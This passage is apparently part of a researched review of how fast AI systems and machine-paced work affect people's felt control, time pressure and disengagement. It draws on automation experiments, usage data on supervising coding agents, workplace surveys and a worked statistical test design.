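Most of these tests measure the system's behaviour, not the speaker's experience. When a test uses recorded or synthetic speech, no speaker is present to feel rushed. *DuplexAct-Bench* (2026) scores 12 voice systems on both content and timing, so a good answer at the wrong moment doesn't count as correct, but neither score comes from users. *TurnNat* (2026) rates how natural the timing is by estimating how likely it would be in a conversation between two people. It was partly a response to earlier work that often relied on listening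 tests or user studies, which are slower but include human judgement. Of the conversation tests described here, only the experiment with virtual characters asked the speakers about their experience, and its results concern slowness rather than pressure.

### Balancing pressure against slowness

The evidence on pressure is thin largely because researchers have rarely changed an AI's timing and asked about hurry in the same experiment.

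| Study | What the researchers varied | Most relevant rating |
|---|---|---|
| Louie and colleagues | Feedback, not speed | Feeling rushed |
| Tan and colleagues | Delay before the first word | Feeling rushed |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pauses, together with wording and status messages | Smoothness, listening and trust |
| Yin and colleagues | Suggestions on request or during typing, with or without a cursor | Quality as a partner |
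| Ferraz and Houf | The opponent and its description | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Working alone or with AI | Feeling rushed, but only within an average |

Only Tan and colleagues did both, and they found no reliable difference. The reports of pressure come from interviews about a timed chat and about a cursor that seemed to chase the writer. Instant replies may be harmless when people can take their time and stressful when someone seems to be waiting, but no experiment here compares those situations.

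Adding the same delay to every reply would frustrate people who want a quick fact, and some would think the system had broken. Tan and colleagues warn that designers could use delay to win trust that an answer doesn't deserve, if a pause makes the answer seem more thoughtful without changing it. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a faster and a more reflective pace, which would also give them back some control over timing.

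To test whether slowing the AI relieves pressure, researchers could repeat the counselling exercise with patients who reply after one, five or 15 seconds, and give only half the counsellors a time limit. They should ask counsellors separately whether replies came too soon and whether they came too late, since both can happen in one conversation. They could also count how often counsellors ask about something the patient has already told them. A drop in both these repeated questions and the feeling of being rushed when replies are slower would be much stronger evidence than interviews alone.

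## Disengagement as seen in behaviour and usage records

A person who can't keep up with a machine may stop trying. Someone who approves an agent's work without reading it no longer has to hurry, so they may report less time pressure just as they stop taking part. Since task results may barely change, researchers look for disengagement in what people attend to and do while the system is running normally.

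| Indicator | How to compute it | Other reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Mind-wandering | Share of surprise questions to which people answer that their thoughts were elsewhere | Tiredness, an easy task |
| Gaze away from the task | Share of time the eyes are off the relevant display | Knowing when to look |
| Time spent before accepting | Time from output to acceptance, divided by the time needed to read it | Skill, or checking by another method |
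| Accepted unchanged | Outputs accepted without edits, divided by all outputs | Better outputs |
| Overrides and interruptions | Overrides divided by recommendations; interrupted turns divided by all turns | Fewer errors to correct |
| Self-started actions | Actions per hour that the person begins without a prompt | The machine now does these steps |

For example, if a report takes three minutes to read and someone accepts it after 15 seconds, they have spent about 8% of the reading time on it. They can't have read all of it, though they may have skimmed it expertly.

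### Mind-wandering under automation

In *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had 17 volunteers operate a simulated drone that had to avoid obstacles, for 45 minutes on each of two days. In the manual session, the volunteers chose whether to pass each obstacle on the left or the right, then clicked to return to course. In the automated session, the autopilot did both and they clicked to acknowledge each decision, so the two sessions required similar numbers of clicks. About every two minutes, they reported on a second screen where their attention had just been: on the task, on something related to it, on something unrelated or on an outside distraction.

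People reported unrelated thoughts in 49% of their answers. In the manual session, this share did not change reliably over time. In the automated session, it was 0.12 to 0.54 standard deviations higher in the second half than in the first, depending on the periods compared. Performance stayed very high in both sessions.

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people may have come to rely on an autopilot that had made almost no mistakes, or that they may have lost their sense of agency and, with it, their motivation. The experiment did not measure the sense of agency, so it can't show which explanation is right.

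The team's *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) tested the first explanation. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot that chose the wrong side at 7% of obstacles in one session and 40% in the other. They trusted the unreliable autopilot less (2.9 against 3.8 out of 5), but their minds wandered about as often in both sessions. Over the 50 minutes, the share of answers reporting unrelated thoughts rose from 30% to 47%. People still acknowledged 98% to 99% of the autopilot's actions, so a log of clicks would have shown almost perfect participation.

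These results count against over-reliance as the main cause, but they don't show that a weaker sense of agency was responsible. The experiment also had no manual session, so the rise in mind-wandering could reflect time spent on a dull task. In the team's later experiment, *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, mind-wandering stayed mostly stable over time, so the rise is not inevitable.

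The questions are better at comparing conditions than at assessing one person. If someone's mind wanders half the time, the share they report over 20 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. More questions would make the figure more precise but would also keep drawing the person back to the task.

### Eye movements

Reaction times can reveal inattention without researchers having to ask about it. But the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* points out that they are useful only when people act regularly, which supervisors of highly automated systems seldom have to do. Cameras can record eye movements even when a supervisor does nothing.

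In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate disengagement from declining alertness. Twelve people watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change the autopilot made followed a rule. The researchers varied the wait between changes from 8 to 92 seconds, assuming that longer waits cause more disengagement.

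After longer waits, people responded more slowly, but their accuracy stayed at about 90%. They had also moved their eyes less and held their gaze in one place for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests they were becoming less alert.

A supervisor could therefore be wide awake but disengaged, although nobody asked participants where their attention was. The accuracy figure also leaves out the roughly one-tenth of trials without a response, even though we would expect a disengaged person to miss responses. Using the eye data, a program could correctly predict whether a response would be slow or fast at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too inaccurate to identify a disengaged operator.

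Pupil size is also an unclear measure. Pupils were slightly smaller during mind-wandering in both of Gouraud and colleagues' 2018 experiments, but the review cites other experiments in which they grew larger.

### Conversations in which people hand over decisions

Records of deployed AI can show what people ask a machine to decide, though they rarely include eye movements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

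In one study of transcripts, a person counts as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal someone's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these three distortions. The third, action distortion, is the closest to disengagement because it involves handing over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

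Each kind has four levels of severity. For action distortion, they are:

- **None:** the AI helps the person clarify their goals, or assists only with technical or low-stakes tasks.
- **Mild:** the person asks for direction on minor decisions but keeps authority.
- **Moderate:** the person regularly hands over some significant decisions.
- **Severe:** the person hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

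One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest. In a validation test, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This standard is lenient, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

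Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives, then expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me". In sense-of-agency terms, they were denying authorship of their own actions. The true rate is probably higher, because regret appears in the records only if the person returned to the same conversation to express it.

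Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain the whole increase. A change in who gives feedback might explain it. If better models cause fewer basic failures, fewer people will rate conversations with those failures, and other kinds of conversation will make up more of the sample.

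Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when people showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, and most of them continued to hold those beliefs. It was well below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such actions by the regret people expressed.

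### How people supervise coding agents

Software that runs an AI agent can record each time a user approves an action or interrupts the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, users approved each action by default but could choose to have every action approved automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

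Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions per turn as a change of strategy, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but longer turns could also explain the rise. If new users' turns lasted one minute and experienced users' turns lasted two, new users would interrupt 5 times per 100 minutes and experienced users 4.5 times. The experienced group also excludes people who gave up on the tool early.

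Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. If the same people did both, they had not withdrawn from the work altogether and may have been saving their attention for larger decisions.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most individual approvals with an automated check for users on its individual and team plans. The approval rate will be less informative about these users because they will have fewer approvals to give.

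Academic data also show that many users still correct their agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent. Even in "vibe coding", where people leave the writing of code to the agent, this type accounted for 36.7% of sessions.

An AI model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of 50 or higher. Among the 50 lowest-scoring sessions, one of the most common problems was that the user stopped the agent before it produced anything useful. A user who exercises control by rightly stopping a bad run can therefore lower the success score.

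### Trust, supervision by exception or giving up

Suppose a user overrides 9 of every 100 proposals an agent makes in the first month and 3 of every 100 in the sixth, and every override corrects a real error. If the agent's errors fell from 12 to 4 per 100 proposals, the user still catches 75% of them, and the drop in overrides reflects justified trust. If the agent still makes 12 errors per 100, the user now catches only 25%. The override rate is the same in both cases, so researchers also need an independent count of the errors.

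Anthropic's internal data fit the first case better. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But a higher success rate doesn't show whether staff still noticed the remaining errors.

Someone with a low catch rate may be supervising by exception, leaving routine steps alone and watching for serious problems, so the rate alone doesn't prove that they have given up. Many people prefer to work this way. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users in which 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve of the 21 also worried about losing their understanding of their own code, which would make it harder to step in.

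**Planted errors** can show whether someone would notice a serious problem. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that approval can become a habit, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly because people who click quickly get through more requests and so were more likely to reach 50.

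A planted error can reveal disengagement only if people have to pay attention to notice it. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, participants caught about 90% of the autopilot's errors even though their minds often wandered. An orange circle warned them of each collision, so they did not have to find the errors themselves.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used errors without such warnings. In 23 of 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to "check" its work. These would appear as checks in a usage log, though they were unlikely to expose the defect. Participants supervised better in a second round, which suggests that some lacked practice rather than interest.

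**Reasons for intervening** show whether people are following the work. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions for an Anthropic analysis. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they intervened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could notice without reading its work. In 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves, a sign of initiative that would not be visible in a count of interruptions.

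*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) classifies users' messages to an agent, separating corrections, rejections of its work, interruptions and redirections from ordinary replies, such as the next instruction. Researchers could use these categories to track whether a user's corrections become rarer while their instructions continue.

Brief questions during use can reveal what a log leaves out. Researchers could ask users what the agent is doing, what would make them stop it and whether they think stopping it would help. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

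| Added evidence | Justified trust | Supervising by exception | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent count of errors | The agent makes few errors | Serious errors are rare, or the person catches them | Errors get through at any rate |
| Planted errors | The person checks more after finding one | The person catches serious errors but misses minor ones | The person misses both and doesn't check more when told |
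| Reasons for intervening | Occasional specific corrections | Corrections at milestones or after signs of trouble | Impatience, or no interventions |
| Brief questions | The person can explain why light checking is enough | The person knows what would make them step in | The person doesn't know what the agent is doing, or sees no point in stepping in |

These patterns can overlap. Someone may stop checking an agent because they have good reason to trust it, then still not check it after an update makes it worse. Repeating the measurements after an update would show this better than a single test.

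### Losses that people may not feel

People can give reassuring answers to brief questions even when they have lost control. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research institute RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that losing agency to AI "might not even feel like a loss" and could feel like convenience or relief. By agency, Boudreaux means people's capacity to set and pursue their own goals, especially as a group. People could lose this capacity while their sense of agency stays intact.

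Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Trends matter more than single figures because many decisions to delegate, each reasonable on its own, may together leave no person deciding anything. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

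Even a complete record of overrides would not capture what Boudreaux calls agenda control, where the AI determines which options people see, because people can't choose an option they don't know exists. Researchers could test for this by adapting Boudreaux's habit of writing down ideas before consulting an AI. They could ask people to list their options first, then count how many the AI leaves out and how many the person still considers.

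The interview presents an argument without data, but other evidence supports it. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval among people who had adopted false beliefs. Players of the dot game felt more in control when the program ignored their wrong commands. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, people rated the task as less demanding when their minds were wandering. Users' calm and satisfaction therefore do not prove that a system is safe.

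A loss of agency that people don't feel does not always harm their experience. One person may gladly hand over a tedious task and never miss it, while another may feel the loss only when the system fails and they no longer know how to take over. Usage records can show that both have withdrawn, but researchers would have to ask them again after such a failure to learn whether either minds.

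## Studies of workers whose pace a machine sets

In machine-paced work, a machine sets the rate, so the next item on a production line arrives whether or not the worker is ready. The worker usually can't stop paying attention without holding up the line, whereas someone supervising a software agent can do so without delaying anything. Researchers were measuring the effects of machine pacing decades before AI was used in offices.

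### The sawmill study

Johansson recalls in *Workplace stress* that in the 1970s Scandinavian trade unions were criticising conditions in mechanised factories, and reformers wanted better evidence. Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström (1978) provided some from a Swedish sawmill. They compared 14 workers they considered at high risk, who cut, edged and graded timber at the machinery's pace, with ten others from the same mill. According to a student summary on GoConqr, the ten were repair and maintenance workers, and everyone in the study worked shifts and earned a piece rate based on the group's output.

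Workers gave urine samples and rated their mood and alertness four times a day, both at work and on a day at home. At the start of the shift, the high-risk group's adrenaline was about twice its resting level, and it kept rising during the day. The other group's started at about 1.5 times its resting level and then fell. The high-risk workers also felt more rushed and irritable, and had more stress-related illness and absences.

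The hormone result alone doesn't show that the work was unpleasant. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), Frankenhaeuser, who worked with Johansson, later suggested that adrenaline rises when people are mentally aroused or doing something demanding, and cortisol when they are distressed. On that view, the adrenaline result is a sign of effort, and the workers' complaints are better evidence of harm.

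The study also cannot show that pace was the cause. The high-risk jobs were monotonous, needed constant concentration and carried more responsibility, since a slow grader could reduce everyone's pay. A grader might feel that pressure even when free to set the pace. The two groups may have differed before they took these jobs, and the study included only 24 people.

Comparisons that hold the speed of work constant give better evidence about pace. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a 1993 study in which blood pressure and heart rate rose more when the pace was imposed on people than when they chose to do the same task at the same rate. Who decides the speed therefore has an effect separate from the speed itself.

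### Demands and control

Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, built a general model on this idea. It predicts that mental strain is greatest when a job makes heavy demands and gives the worker little say in how to meet them. One way to write this is

strain = a × demands + b × lack of control + c × demands × lack of control

Suppose demands and lack of control are each either 0 or 1, and that *a* and *b* are both 1. A job with both problems has a strain of 2 if *c* is 0, because the two effects add up, and a strain of 3 if *c* is 1, because each makes the other's effect worse.

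Machine pacing can raise demands and remove control at once, so it looks harmful whether *c* is 0 or 1. The value matters when choosing a remedy. If *c* is 0, a button that lets workers pause the line reduces strain equally on slow and fast lines. If *c* is 1, the button reduces strain twice as much on the fast line, and so partly protects workers from the speed.

Karasek found the predicted combined effect of job demands and control in national surveys from Sweden and the United States. Later research supports separate effects that add together much better than it supports an extra effect from the combination. *Ten years on*, by Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues, reviewed 83 studies published between 1998 and 2007. Demands and control each had an effect on general psychological well-being in almost every study with a large enough sample. Support for effects on well-being at work was weaker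 in studies that followed people over time than in surveys that questioned them once.

Evidence on physical health is mixed, but most of it suggests that job strain is harmful. *Is job strain a major source of cardiovascular disease risk?* (2004) reviews 17 longitudinal studies. Eight found a significant link between job strain and heart disease, and three found a positive link that was not significant. According to the review, errors in most of these studies would have hidden a real effect more often than they created a false one.

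### How common machine pacing is

In the European Working Conditions Survey, workers have reported whether their pace depends on the automatic speed of a machine or the movement of a product. About a fifth of workers in the European Union said it did in 2005. Other items have covered customer demands, production targets and a boss's direct control, so researchers can distinguish machine pacing from other influences on pace.

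The latest wave, Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, consists of 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Over the past 15 years, its index of work intensity has improved for men and worsened for women. A minority of workers report algorithmic management, in which software allocates tasks, schedules work or monitors performance. The share varies widely between occupations and sectors.

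An index of work intensity can't show whether a machine sets the pace, and having more say over work doesn't always mean less pressure. Eurofound reports that more factors determine the pace of employees in autonomous teams, who can plan their own work. Their pace may depend on colleagues and customers instead of a conveyor belt.

Technology can also add work without setting its pace. Social Europe's *Four Decades of Data Reveal a European Workforce Transformed Beyond Recognition* (2026) reports that technology had created extra tasks for over 40% of workers. Few of these tasks can have come from generative AI, because only 12% of workers in the same survey used it in their jobs, according to *Europe's workers value safety, trust and well-being*.

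### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known survey of AI fatigue comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. In January 2026, BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large companies in the United States. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) report the results in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a yes-or-no question that asked workers who used AI whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools excessively, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". It reports that 14% said yes. The question covers any time in the past, so one bad afternoon counts as much as daily exhaustion. It also asks people to identify the cause of their fatigue, which they may not know.

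Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *'AI brain fry' is real*). Bedard told Rogelberg that for these workers "things were moving too fast" and there were too many decisions to make. Workers rated their productivity higher with two tools than with one, and higher still with three, but lower with four or more.

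Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds* reports that using AI for routine tasks was associated with 15% lower burnout scores, but not with less mental fatigue. Someone can therefore be glad to lose the dull work and still be worn out by checking the rest. The employer may matter as much as the tool, since fatigue scores were 12% higher among workers whose employers expected more of them because of AI, and 28% lower among those whose employers valued work-life balance.

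The survey also found that 34% of workers who reported brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. If 14% of the whole sample reported brain fry, that is about 208 people. The nine-point difference would then have a 95% margin of error of about seven points, so the true difference could be small.

### Watching people work with AI

Ranganathan and Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, watched people at work in a technology company with 200 employees instead of surveying them once. The study ran from April to December 2025 (Willison, 2026). The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them (ITPro, *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*).

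In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described regularly spending time on site, attending meetings and conducting more than 40 interviews. Ye said work became more intense in three ways. People took on tasks that others would once have done, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several pieces of work going at once.

Ye was most surprised that people felt differently during the work than when they looked back on it. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and new abilities. Looking back on their work more broadly, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Short questions asked during use might therefore record only the momentum.

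The study is good evidence of how AI can intensify work when nobody orders people to speed up. It can't show how often this happens, because it covers one company and has no comparison group of people working without AI.

A faster tool doesn't have to speed up its user if the user can decide what to do with the time it saves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), which had funding from the Bank of Korea, used a representative survey of Korean workers. It found that 51.8% used generative AI for work and that the technology reduced working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job, and output changed by nearly the same amount for workers who saved more time as for those who saved less.

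### Developers who supervise several agents

Software developers are the clearest current case, because many now run several coding agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people at Microsoft who regularly did this, most often with three sessions. It cites measurements showing that an agent writes 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. Three agents writing at once would produce text roughly 20 to 26 times as fast as their supervisor could read it, though supervisors don't need to read every word.

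All 14 participants described an extra burden of coordinating and monitoring. Many had started running parallel sessions to fill the time they spent waiting for one agent. With five or six running, one developer was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others discovered that an agent had stopped some time earlier with a question they had missed. One described such delays as "wasting my agent's time". Unlike a machine on a production line, the agent waits for the person, but the person can still feel that they are holding it up.

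Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that helped people plan the work and showed which agent needed attention. Sixteen developers each worked on one set of coding tasks with the dashboard and another set without it, for up to 20 minutes per set.

| Measure | Without the dashboard | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
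| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Felt control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Only the first three differences were reliable. With the dashboard, developers kept up with the agents much better but did not clearly feel more in control of them. With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from a small loss of felt control to a gain of more than a point. The interviews suggest a reason why felt control might not improve as much. Switching between sessions by hand had made people rebuild their picture of what each agent was doing. They did this less often with the dashboard, and one said they were "not thinking as hard".

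*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a larger survey of 203 developers, found a similar mixture of relief and strain. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, half of all respondents both said this and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. The most common complaint was having to understand and review code they had not written (59%).

*Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) suggests why directing agents might be tiring even when it saves effort. Developers normally work through a hard stretch of a task and then reach an easier one, where their progress helps them keep going. Agents shorten the easy part, and constant switching makes it harder to become absorbed, so the work can feel like it is "always going uphill". This explanation is drawn from developers' accounts and still needs testing.

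### When a target adds to the pace

The pace of AI can also affect people who are not using it at that moment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month.

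The company roughly reached this target after ten months. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

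These figures are what we would expect if reviewers could no longer keep up, but the study did not measure how they felt. Some may have been happy to leave routine checks to the company's automated reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so outcomes alone would not have revealed the strain on reviewing.

### Being outpaced and fear of falling behind

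People who say they can't keep up with AI may mean that a tool works too fast for them, that their employer expects too much, or that the technology is changing faster than they can learn it. Research on technostress, the strain of using and adapting to technology, has separate terms for some of these. Techno-overload is having to work more or faster because of technology, techno-uncertainty is the strain caused by constant updates, and techno-insecurity is the fear of losing one's job to technology.

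de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, collected written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. When they asked about difficult experiences with AI, 59 people described extra or more intense work, and 63 said that AI made software harder to understand, control or maintain. When they asked about careers, 55 described insecurity about jobs and 31 felt pressure to keep adapting. People could appear in several groups. The questions asked for stressful experiences, so the counts show what kinds of stress occur better than how common they are.

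Even techno-overload combines pressure from a fast tool with pressure from a demanding boss. One participant said that managers who believed AI made everything faster were "giving me more work to do in less time". The tool may not have outpaced this person. The table lists suggested questions that would separate the sources of pressure.

| Source of pressure | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
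| The tool, during a task | Agents stop for answers while their supervisor is busy with another session (Long and colleagues) | During this task, did the tool produce work faster than you could check it? |
| The employer | Bosses shorten deadlines because AI is fast (de Souza Santos and colleagues) | Has your employer given you less time for tasks because of AI? |
| Technological change in general | There are new things to learn every week (de Souza Santos and colleagues) | Do you worry that your skills are going out of date? |

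Like the NASA-TLX rating of hurry, the brain fry question would not separate these sources. The right change depends on the source. Slowing an agent down could help a person it outpaces, but it would make things worse for a person with a fixed deadline and do nothing for someone worried about their career.

### What a single survey can't show about cause

Most of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning they question each person once. If heavy AI users are more exhausted, AI may have exhausted them, or they may have turned to AI for help because they were already exhausted. *Longitudinal studies in organizational stress research* (Zapf et al., 1996) found that about half of the longitudinal studies it reviewed had tested for effects in this reverse direction, and about a third found some evidence of them.

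A third factor, such as task difficulty, can also produce a link between AI use and workload. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), 22 developers rated their workload lower with AI than without it when researchers set the tasks. In their ordinary work, they rated the tasks they did with AI as more demanding. AI may make real work harder even though it made the set tasks easier, but the developers may equally have saved it for their hardest tasks.

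*From Gains to Strains* (2025) links AI adoption to burnout among developers through organisational pressure and workload, and finds that autonomy and time to learn reduce the effect. This fits Karasek's model well. But the study has the same difficulty, because a badly run company might push AI on its staff, overload them and deny them autonomy all at once, in which case removing the AI would change little.

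Workplace surveys also miss people who have left. If 100 people start using a fast tool, 40 of them feel outpaced and half of those 40 quit, a survey a year later would find 20 outpaced people among the remaining 80. The share would have fallen from 40% to 25%, although the tool had not changed and nobody had adapted to it.

Following people over time helps with some of these problems. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. This removes the effect of lasting differences between developers, but the developers still chose when to start. A company could do better by giving a tool to its teams in random order and asking everyone, including those who leave, the same questions about pace before and after.

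## Combining the measures to detect harm

A company can find out what a tool changes by giving it to its teams in random order. To decide whether the change harms anyone, it needs several measures of the same people, because ratings can miss a loss of control that nobody notices, logs can miss distress, and task scores can miss both. Evaluators have little agreed procedure to follow. *Test Methods and Metrics for Effective HRI in Real-World Human-Robot Teams* (Bagchi, Marvel and colleagues, 2021) describes the shortage of consistent test methods as a key barrier to effective teamwork with robots. Evaluators can still assemble a test from existing measures.

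### Designing the test

Suppose an insurance company has an AI system that proposes decisions on claims, and a clerk approves or corrects each one. A new claim appears every 60 seconds. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

The evaluator writes down the suspected harm specifically enough that the results could contradict it. For example, the evaluator might write that when claims arrive automatically, clerks feel less in control of their decisions and check fewer of them, even though accuracy stays the same. "The system is stressful" would be too vague, because almost any result could fit it.

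The right comparison depends on which effect is being tested. A slower version, with a claim every 90 seconds, would test the effect of speed. An adjustable version, where the next claim appears when the clerk asks for it, would test the effect of who sets the pace. A less active version, where the AI summarises the claim but leaves the decision to the clerk, would test the effect of how much the machine does. Removing the AI altogether would change all three at once, so the study could not separate their effects.

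The company chooses the adjustable version. Clerks may also work more slowly with it, so a careful evaluator would add a version that delivers claims automatically at the rate each clerk chose. Half the clerks start with each version, so that practice doesn't favour either. In the driving experiment by George and colleagues, every driver drove manually first, so practice could explain part of any difference between manual and automated driving.

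**Record four things side by side.** One measure of each kind is enough for a first test.

| Kind of measure | In the claims example |
|---|---|
| Task result | Share of decisions that an independent reviewer considers correct |
| Rating | "How much control did you have over your last ten decisions?" (1–7), with new claims paused |
| Timing | Lag: the time between a claim's arrival and the clerk starting on it |
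| Behaviour | Share of claims for which the clerk opens the supporting documents before approving |

If a clerk needs 63 seconds per claim and a new claim arrives every 60 seconds, the lag grows by three seconds per claim and reaches five minutes after 100 claims. A clerk can keep the lag at zero by hurrying, so the evaluator also needs the behavioural measure.

Measures chosen to judge productivity may not be suitable for detecting harm. Riedelbauch, Höllerich and Henrich (2023), in *Benchmarking Teamwork of Humans and Cobots*, consider functional delay redundant for judging productivity because idle time already includes the waits. But idle time doesn't show when a machine starts too early, which is what matters to someone it outpaces.

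Adding more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company tests four independent measures at the usual 5% level, a harmless system has a 19% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). The evaluator should therefore name the main measure, here the rating of control, in advance.

The company occasionally **plants a wrong decision**, such as a payment on an expired policy, and stops the payment if the clerk approves it. These errors should be rare. George and colleagues put a failure into every automated drive, each less than two minutes long. This works well for studying how drivers intervene, but it keeps them more alert than months of nearly faultless automation would. Two planted errors a day among some 360 claims would be more realistic, and each clerk would see about 40 over four weeks. With that many errors, a clerk's catch rate of 80% would have a standard error of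 about six percentage points.

Planted errors also need a clear right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but a reviewer might still reasonably judge the process fair. A reviewer who lets this case through may still be paying attention.

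Clerks use each version for four weeks, and the main comparison uses ratings from the last week of each. Ratings from the first day would combine the effects of the system with the effects of learning to use it, and ratings of hurry can fall with practice, as they did among the counsellors who practised with AI patients. The company also keeps the data of anyone who quits.

Before the test, the company has to decide how large a loss of felt control it will tolerate. Otherwise it could look at the results and choose a limit that its system passes. To set the limit, it could run a pilot in which people rate their control with both versions and say whether they want the system changed. If ratings fall by an average of 1.0 among those who want a change and 0.2 among the others, a limit of 0.5 would be reasonable.

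### A worked example

Forty clerks use both versions in this invented test. Felt control averages 5.4 with the adjustable version and 4.5 with the automatic one, a fall of 0.9 points. The standard deviation of the clerks' individual differences is 1.5, so

standard error = 1.5 / √40 ≈ 0.24

95% interval = −0.9 ± 2.02 × 0.24 ≈ −1.4 to −0.4

The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that clerks felt less in control with the automatic version. But the company wanted to know whether the loss is larger than 0.5. The system would pass as acceptable only if the whole interval lay above −0.5, and it fails because the interval extends down to −1.4, nearly three times the tolerated loss. The data don't show that the loss exceeds the limit either. That would require the whole interval to lie below −0.5, but it extends up to −0.4, so a tolerable loss of 0.45 also fits the data.

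| 95% interval for the change in felt control | Conclusion with a tolerated loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to +0.2 | Acceptable, with no clear loss |
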